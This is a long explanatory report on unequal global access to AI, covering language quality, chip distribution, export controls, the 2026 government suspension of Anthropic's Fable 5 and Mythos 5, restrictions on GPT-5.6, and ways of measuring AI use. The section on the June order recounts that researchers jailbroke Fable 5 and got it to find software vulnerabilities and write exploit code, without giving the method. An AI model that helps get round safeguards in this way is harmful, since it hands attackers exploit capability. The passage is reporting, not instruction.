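If models' weakness in a language limits their use, use should rise when they improve in that language. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of working-age people in Japan who use AI rose by 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 points worldwide, and attributes part of Japan's increase to models' better Japanese. On a standard knowledge test in Japanese, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% and GPT-4o about 80%, and the gap with English fell from 20 points to 9. Accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from 51% in early models to over 90%.

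The timing fits poorly. GPT-4o came out in 2024, well before the surge. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, but MultiLingual's *GPT-5* reports that in OpenAI's own tests the model's reasoning version was only marginally better in Japanese and Korean than OpenAI's earlier model o3, and its standard version was slightly worse. Many people may have moved to GPT-5 from a model weaker than o3 and noticed a larger improvement, but they would also have noticed that it was better at everything else. English scores rose over the same years, and a model has to know medicine as well as Japanese to pass a Japanese medical exam.

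Growth in other countries makes the language explanation less convincing. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 34% in Japan and 18% worldwide. It also grew by 26% in El Salvador and 25% in Russia, although models already worked well in both countries' main languages. In Mongolia it grew by 32%, even though *Left Behind* found models far worse in Mongolian than in English. Microsoft also cites new national policies and a wider choice of AI products in Japan, and strong demand and widespread smartphones across Asia. Models' better Japanese probably helped, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors. A sounder test would compare AI use in different countries before and after a release that improved models in some of their languages but not others.

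### Who uses English instead

People can also get around a model's weakness in their own language by writing in English. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied nearly 690,000 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, sampling up to 250 regular users from each of 227 countries and territories. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of people who know English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower.

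Other languages were rare in the chats until models scored about 65 in them on a multilingual test. Above that score, the better models were at a language, the more people used it. Average scores were 65 for European and American languages, 58 for Asian and Oceanian languages, and 41 for the five African languages. African languages were almost absent from the chats.

Daepp and Slaughter conclude that people turn to English when models serve their own language badly. That's plausible, but people who know English may have been the first to try the chatbot. Schoolwork may be another reason. Schooling was the most common use in two-thirds of countries, and its share was larger in poorer countries, while leisure's share was larger in richer ones. In much of Africa, pupils do their schoolwork in English, so many would write to a chatbot in English even if it were fluent in their first language.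 Students in poor countries may also have adopted AI earlier than other people there, while workers there and elsewhere may have used other products. The data are from 2024, and models have since improved in many languages.

### Working in a poorly served language

When models work poorly in a local language, scientists usually suffer less than officials, because most scientific papers are in English and a model can help scientists who find English hard to write. A malaria laboratory can have a model summarise the literature on drug resistance. It will have more trouble using a model on interviews in which village health workers explain, in their own language, why patients stop taking the pills. Foreign laboratories are also unlikely to supply this kind of evidence.

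Officials receive tax appeals, land records and complaints in the languages citizens speak, and have to reply in those languages. Translating everything into English first saves tokens, but mistakes in the translation carry through to the decision. A bilingual official can catch them by comparing the translation with the original, but a citizen who reads only Santali cannot check a wrong answer about a pension that way.

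Safeguards may be weaker too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch harmful text. Both methods need examples, which are as scarce in Santali as any other text. Petrov and colleagues warn that companies have previously offered technology in many languages but moderated content in only some of them, with "dire societal consequences". Facebook's failure to control hate speech in Myanmar is the best-known case. Daepp and Slaughter note that models' results on safety tests also differ between languages, so people who gain access to AI could still suffer more harm from it. Neither paper measures how much weaker the safeguards are. A health ministry that approves a chatbot after testing it only in English therefore doesn't know what it will tell patients in other languages, and needs fluent speakers to test it in each one.

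## Where the computing power is, and controls on exporting chips

A health ministry that wants to test a chatbot in Santali, or adapt a model to the language, needs suitable computers, and most of these are in the United States. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of chips connected to work on a single job), China has 15% and all other countries together have 10%. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports that only 32 countries host data centres specialised in AI, and that Africa and Latin America, home to about a quarter of the world's people, have 3% of the world's AI computing power.

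### How researchers count chips

The 75% figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). They searched company announcements, lists of supercomputers and other public sources for systems with AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the largest system at the time. They estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's total. Coverage is uneven because governments publish more about their computers than companies do. The dataset includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. Chinese figures are particularly incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds.

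The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The American systems in the dataset had about five times the performance of the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, but almost eight times when measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, a unit that gives more weight to chips that can do faster, less precise arithmetic. The United States had 850,000 H100 equivalents, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000.

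Two other methods give similar results for the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimated that the United States had 67% of the electric power capacity of AI data centres in 2024. The American share is therefore fairly certain, even though each count is incomplete.

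The figures for poorer countries are less reliable. By March 2025 a system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s to reach the 1% threshold, so a university centre with 500 chips was not counted, even if it was the largest in its country. The location of chips also doesn't show who uses or owns them. A laboratory in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, some of it in data centres abroad.

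### What a country needs chips for

An office that uses a model over the internet needs no AI chips of its own, but the documents it submits often go to computers in another country. That country's government could end the service.

Running an open-weight model domestically can take anything from one chip to several servers. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 35 chips, or five servers with the usual eight chips each. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the largest system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip including the equipment around it. At that price, the five servers cost $1.4 million, before electricity and staff. The same money would pay for nearly 1.5 million tasks at GPT-6.2 Sol's average cost, so a single ministry would rarely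 save money by running the model itself, but it would gain control over the servers and its data. If it rents servers abroad, the developer still can't withdraw the model, but the cloud company can cut off access to the servers, and the ministry's files leave the country.

Adapting a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer stores several extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs two H100s and one with 70 billion needs 14. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of the parameters need far less memory, and the 8-billion-parameter model then fits on one chip. The work may take only hours or days, so renting chips makes sense. Renting them abroad has little disadvantage unless the training data are confidential, such as patient records that a hospital cannot legally export.

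A country can test a closed model without owning chips, by paying to use it. But if a ministry sends private test questions to the developer's computers, the developer could see them. Some safety tests examine a model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights. A country can run these tests on an open-weight model with the same hardware that runs the model, but for a closed model it needs the developer's permission, however many chips it owns. Staff are often scarcer than chips, and the United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

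The hardware needed for training varies widely. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) showed that four chips could train a small language model with a billion parameters in 18 days. xAI's Colossus supercomputer drew 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. On the trend that Pilz and colleagues found, the leading system of mid-2026 would cost $14 billion and draw 600 megawatts. Few companies can rent out hardware on that scale, and a government can stop them from renting it to particular customers, as the United States did with Chinese companies in November 2026.

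### Which countries may buy American chips

American companies design most AI chips, and US law covers many chips that factories abroad make with American technology. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to other countries under US arms embargoes, to much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and to foreign subsidiaries of companies from the embargoed countries. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied to subsidiaries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

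In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, which could buy advanced chips without restriction. The bottom tier was 23 embargoed countries and Macau, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025). All other countries, including India, Brazil, Nigeria and Poland, were in the middle tier. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that buyers without special authorisation in each middle-tier country could together import up to 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with the United States.

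Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. That many chips can run more than 40 copies of Kimi K3, and the White House said that most orders from universities and hospitals were below this limit. The caps would therefore have restricted companies that wanted to train frontier models or build large clouds, but would have affected few scientists.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule formally remained in place, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) from the GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Commerce Department sent a new rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A government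 planning a data centre in those 18 months could not know how many chips it would be allowed to buy.

The United States loosened its controls on chip exports to China for a time. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip slightly older than the company's best, case by case instead of normally refusing them. One condition, published in the Federal Register, capped shipments to China and Macau at half of the product's US sales. China then limited imports itself. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent arrived only in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then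 stopped shipping them without explaining why.

The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and formally abolishes the three tiers. The older licence requirements for embargoed countries, the Middle East and Central Asia apply again, and the rule extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

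Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence in the five added countries if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian university can buy the same chips. This encourages Brazil to rent compute from American companies, a dependence that many national programmes aim to reduce.

The rule also restricts renting out computing power. The Bureau had held since 2009 that this was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company could legally use chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide companies from embargoed countries with more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centres that already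 provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

Most of sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia now faces neither a cap nor a general licence requirement. A Kenyan university can buy American chips if it can afford them and has the electricity to run them. The exceptions include some of the world's poorest countries, such as Somalia and South Sudan, which are under arms embargoes.

### Effects on research

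The controls' effect on China's supply of chips is clearer than their effect on its research. Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, partly because the controls also cover foreign memory and manufacturing equipment. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

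Smuggling made up some of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimated the amount from allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and, separately, from evidence of resale inside China, and the two ranges overlapped. The median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, but the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

In 2025 Chinese developers produced 35 notable models to the Americans' 59, with about a seventh of the compute. That is roughly four times as many models per unit of compute. This ratio overstates China's efficiency, because it ignores the models' size and quality, many American chips serve customers instead of researchers, and Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. Still, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed frontier. The export controls seem to have limited how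 much AI China can run more than they have limited what its researchers know how to build. We don't know how far ahead Chinese developers would be without the controls, because there is no comparable country that didn't face them.

Export controls on chips may also raise costs for users outside China. DeepSeek charges more at busy times, as one would expect from a company short of chips, and a start-up in Nairobi pays those higher prices too. However, DeepSeek has not blamed the controls, and rising demand would also push up prices.

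Universities offer better evidence on scarce compute, because deep learning suddenly made computing power much more valuable to AI researchers in 2012. Ahmed and Wahed studied the effects of this change in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They estimated how many papers each group of institutions would have published without the breakthrough and compared that with the actual number. Large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities published more papers at AI conferences than estimated, while universities ranked from 201 to 500 published fewer. Analysis of the papers' text suggested that compute was the reason, though the leading universities also had an advantage in hiring.

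Companies' share of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset grew from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compared research within countries and linked the combination of AI and supercomputing to greater scientific output. In most of its estimates, the added benefit of the combination was about as large as that of AI alone. But laboratories with supercomputers also tend to have more money and better-known scientists, so the chips probably explain only part of the difference.

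### National compute programmes

Many governments have decided to pay for compute themselves. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. That is an average of €4.3 billion (roughly $5 billion) each. On the trend that Pilz and colleagues describe, the leading system would cost just under three times as much in mid-2026 and $50 billion in 2028. The gigafactories could serve European companies and scientists well, but none is likely to be large enough to train a world-leading model.

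India has chosen a cheaper approach. Its government funds a pool of about 18,000 chips and subsidises access for start-ups and researchers. At Colossus's price per chip, such a pool would cost about $630 million. It has about 0.1% of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a pool that stayed the same size would lose nine-tenths of its share in two years. It could not then be used to compete at the frontier, but a malaria laboratory could still use it to analyse as many genomes as before.

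Critics of such programmes reply that the money would do more good helping people use AI. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and less than 5% have basic digital skills, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). The Bank recommends investing in connectivity, skills and local data as well as compute, and points to "small AI" that runs on ordinary devices. A tax office with paper files gains nothing from a national supercomputer, and chips lose value quickly, whereas digitised records and trained inspectors remain useful when a better model comes out.

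The best argument for owning chips is that they protect a country against losing access to foreign AI services. The United Nations panel says that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy, leverage and national security. A country that buys chips from Nvidia still depends on the United States, but losing access to American technology would harm it more slowly. A provider can cut off an API in an afternoon, while chips already in a data centre keep working for years. This protection is most valuable for confidential records and essential services, which need hundreds or thousands of chips at most, so it doesn't justify trying to match Colossus.

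For most poor countries, adopting AI deserves most of the money, and a small pool of shared computing power would meet much of the remaining need. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing already gives researchers across southern Africa access to its machines, so neighbouring countries don't have to build their own. A government that is unsure how much computing power its scientists would use could first pay for them to rent chips abroad for a year, while keeping confidential data at home. It could then buy hardware only if the scientists use what they rent.

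## Governments and companies that limit who may use a model

Governments and companies can restrict who uses a model, so access depends on more than money, language data and chips. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. By midnight, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer in the world (Kahn, 2026). Fable 5, the only one of the two on general sale, stayed off until 1 July.

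### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

The first restriction of 2026 was Anthropic's own decision. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers got a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides the company itself, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All 11 have their headquarters in the United States.

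On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the 50 or so that already had access. The countries included India, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, France and Germany, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. Malawi has about 22 million inhabitants, so even an attack on its power company that blacked out the whole country would affect far fewer people. Malawi still benefits when Microsoft fixes software that Malawian ministries use, but it has to wait for someone else to find the flaws in its own systems.

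Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing members. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users and kept its older models available.

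On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign members, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

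Two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Approved organisations could also use versions with weaker safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

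These limits on general-purpose models did not last long. OpenAI now sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model of the same name as available to all paying users. The Mythos models are still restricted. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

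### The security reason and the objections

The government issued the June order after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. A jailbreak that removed all the safeguards would be a good reason to act within hours, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and anyone could then use abilities that Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous to sell.

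Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak. It gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the result is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get from a Chinese model.

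The company also objected to the process, saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair procedure based on technical facts. It warned that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This objection is hard to answer because no developer knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak.

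OpenAI raised a similar concern in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), arguing that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders against cyberattacks and partners abroad. The company complied with the government's request because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

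Officially, cooperation was voluntary. President Trump had told agencies in a 2 June executive order to set up a system in which companies could give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz points out that a list of approved customers went beyond that system. The government had also just shut down a competitor's best models, so OpenAI had good reason not to refuse.

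Anthropic got its models back after training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers everywhere got a slightly less useful model. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Other governments had little say. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for British citizens.

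### Is using a model an export?

Under American export law, an engineer in California who shows controlled technical information or source code to a foreign colleague can be making an export, even though nothing crosses a border. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Sending a model's weights to a server in Kenya would be an ordinary export, because a file leaves the country. Someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights.

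For years the Commerce Department held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives only the results of a calculation. By the same reasoning, a Kenyan official who asks Claude to check a spreadsheet receives only a checked spreadsheet. The counterargument is that someone who can direct a model to find security flaws benefits from the technology without possessing it. Some answers, such as a working exploit or a chip design, might also be technical information that the law already controls. That would justify controlling those answers, many of which Anthropic's classifiers already try to block, but it is a weaker reason to keep a foreign economist from using the model at all.

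In June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's Fable 5, then dropped it once the company had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it, so the government obtained the commitments without having to defend its power to impose the requirement. In November the department also began to require licences for some remote use of chips, so it apparently no longer considers itself bound by its older view.

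Whether companies start to check users' nationality may matter more to other countries than the legal answer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need such checks. In June Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so the order hurt American customers just as much, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. If companies had already been checking every customer's nationality, the government could have shut out foreigners for months with much less harm to Americans.

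### Country lists, ownership rules and vetted users

Companies limit where they offer their models. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, among other countries. At first, users needed an IP address and a phone number in a supported country to open an account. In July 2024, OpenAI took further steps to block users in unsupported countries after repeatedly detecting API traffic from China. Google's Gemini had similar limits. China also restricted ChatGPT, so scientists there faced restrictions from both OpenAI and their own government.

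Friendly countries may also have to wait for access. Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, did not become available in the European Union until July 2023. Claude followed in May 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT made chatbots famous.

Some rules depend on who owns the customer. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms headquartered in unsupported countries such as China, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned business in Nairobi therefore can't buy Claude, although a Kenyan-owned competitor can.

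Other programmes give selected customers a more capable version than the public gets. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has three levels, according to the news site Claw Times. Ordinary customers get GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, verified security workers get a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests, and defenders of critical infrastructure can get GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the least. Anthropic plans to expand its own Cyber Verification Program in the same way.

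Such programmes have a sound purpose, because the same request can come from a hospital's security team or from a gang that wants to blackmail the hospital. But they also make access depend partly on a customer's reputation. GPT-5.6's safeguards can pause an answer while a second model checks it for biological or cyber misuse, and OpenAI admits that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work. They could plausibly interrupt a malaria laboratory that edits parasite genes. An American university with a well-known biosafety office would probably get an exemption more easily than a laboratory in Blantyre, Malawi, that is unknown to the company.

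### China's draft controls

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so countries that want an alternative in case the United States cuts off their access also depend on what China lets its companies release. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

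This is nearly the opposite of the American order in June, which stopped foreigners from using a model on Anthropic's computers. China would let foreigners keep using hosted models but would control which models companies install on computers abroad. An official could still use DeepSeek's free app as before, but a tax ministry that wants a Chinese company to install an unreleased model on its own servers might have to wait for a licence from Beijing.

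The exemption protects existing work built on Chinese models. The Ugandan developers who used Qwen 3 for their Sunflower model can keep it, because Alibaba published the weights long ago. But they can't be sure of getting its successors, because the simpler licensing process still requires a license, and a published model will fall behind within a year or so if no new one follows. Even before the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

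### How allies have responded

America's allies have mostly tried to become approved users. Four of the other six G7 countries had organisations in the June expansion of Glasswing, as did India and South Korea. Approval gave them limited protection. Ten days later, the order applied equally to a Japanese bank's security team and a Russian one, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Foreign members could presumably keep using the older Mythos Preview, since the order covered only the two new models.

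Business ties have also continued to grow. Anthropic has opened an office in Seoul. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and public agencies. If the US government repeated the June order against all Claude models, an Indian agency using one of those products would lose it, even though its contract was with an Indian company.

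India's pool of chips and Europe's planned gigafactories offer some independence, but both began before June 2026, so they are not a response to the order. An Indian laboratory that lost access to Fable 5 would still have to run a weaker model on those chips.

### What Italy's ban did

Researchers have studied two earlier limits, both from 2023, when models were much weaker and had fewer substitutes. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The ban was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries. They used activity records from GitHub, a code-sharing website where anyone can see what users did in public projects and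 when.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. That figure counted only releases of finished software, which are rare, and the programmers' total activity did not change. The same economists replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after. They found no overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to do some recorded work in the first two days, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers resolved fewer of the problems that users had reported.

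*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found the reverse for beginners. It compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over the eight weeks before Italy's ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the ban, relative to the other two countries, and then recovered. Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although that estimate is less certain.

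The longer study is the better guide because software takes more than four days to write. Although it found a drop in average output, output was clearly lower only in the first week of the ban, and less clearly in the fourth. The ban was also easy to get around. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on OpenAI's technology, kept working. A ban on all such tools would probably have reduced output by more than 6.4%.

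Forecasting companies' profits is closer to a finance ministry's work than programming is. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. Bad news about those companies can't explain the difference, because both groups covered them.

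### Scientists in unsupported countries

Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks, but scientists in China and Russia never had official access. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs that these scientists used it anyway. The researchers took abstracts of scientific papers written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the polished abstracts from the originals. This was easier because early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers then ran the program on tens of thousands of preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them.

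By August 2023, before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public, about 22% of preprints from China showed signs of ChatGPT use, compared with 11% from countries with legal access. Over the whole period studied, which ended in March 2024, use was higher in countries without legal access than in those with it, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and by 2.2 points in a sample drawn mostly from other sciences. There was no clear difference in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

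Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want such help, so Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison with only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the unsupported countries. However, more than 80% of the preprints from unsupported countries came from China, so this test mostly compares China with its neighbours. The study shows that the restrictions failed to keep ChatGPT out of Chinese laboratories. They may still have reduced its use, but nobody knows how much Chinese scientists would have used it without them. The program examined only abstracts, so it may have missed scientists who used ChatGPT to write code or analyse data.

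### Would workarounds still work?

In 2023, limits on access depended on where a user appeared to be. Bao and colleagues describe a market that soon sold ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and connections through servers in permitted countries. These workarounds are much less useful when a company checks who the customer is. Anthropic admits an organisation to Glasswing only if it meets security requirements, and the US government approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one. A VPN can't get anyone approved in these ways, and it couldn't have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic had switched the models off for everybody.

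Heavy use is also harder to hide than light use. A scientist can polish an abstract in a minute on a borrowed account, but a hundred agents working through the night cost thousands of dollars and create traffic that a provider may well notice. Some users will still evade identity checks, as some buyers have evaded licences for chips, because an approved customer can resell access or an employee can share it. But a laboratory that relies on a reseller could lose its account halfway through an analysis.

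Institutions have fewer ways around a limit than individuals do. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs on work devices. A tax office can't send taxpayers' files through an anonymous reseller, and a health ministry can't justify buying model access from one to an auditor. A strict limit would therefore probably harm government offices more than it harms individual scientists, who can more easily experiment on their own laptops.

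People who lose access now have better alternatives. When Fable 5 disappeared in June, its users could switch to Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model, so they lost only Fable 5's advantage over those models, which is small for much office work and large for science. The shutdown doesn't show how much foreigners lost compared with Americans, because Americans lost access at the same time.

An office can prepare for the next shutdown by testing a second model from a different country and keeping its software compatible with both. A tax office that had done this could have switched to Kimi on the Saturday morning and resumed its audits by Monday.

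## How much AI is used in different countries

A country can have every leading AI model on sale and still use them little. According to Microsoft, 31% of working-age Americans used AI in early 2026, which ranked the United States 21st in the world, behind Spain, Hungary and South Korea. The share in the United Arab Emirates was 70%. Each AI company has data only on its own customers, so every international comparison is an estimate based on partial data. Most of these estimates miss more people in poor countries than in rich ones.

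### Counting users from Windows computers

The broadest estimates come from Microsoft. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Windows computers send Microsoft usage data unless the owner opts out, and the data include visits to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and other AI services. The researchers drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. They multiply the share of the remaining people who use AI by an estimate of how many working-age people have a computer. They can't observe phone users, so they estimate their number by assuming that AI use is divided between phones and computers in the same proportion as web traffic in general.

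Suppose 20% of a country's Windows users use AI and 30% of working-age people have a computer. Then 6% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones carry one and a half times as much web traffic as computers, the method adds 9 percentage points for phones and subtracts 0.5 points for people who use both. The estimate is 14.5%, and most of it comes from the assumption about phones. In countries where most people go online only by phone, that assumption affects the estimate more than Microsoft's observations do.

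Other adjustments make countries' estimates less extreme. Where few people opt in to sharing their data, as in parts of Europe, the researchers combine the country's figure with the global average. If a country's opt-in rate is half the average, the two figures count equally, so an observed 40% becomes 27.5% when the global average is 15%. The researchers also treat the country with the fewest computers per person as if 10% of people had one, to keep its estimate from falling close to zero.

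Microsoft has too little data to estimate AI use separately for many African countries, so it gives them a regional average. For the first half of 2025, Nigeria, Niger and Ghana all have a figure of 8.7%, and Malawi, Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique all have 8.9%. Data are also limited for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Microsoft's figures are useful for comparing large groups of countries, but they can't show whether AI use is higher in Malawi or Mozambique.

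### Counts based on one product

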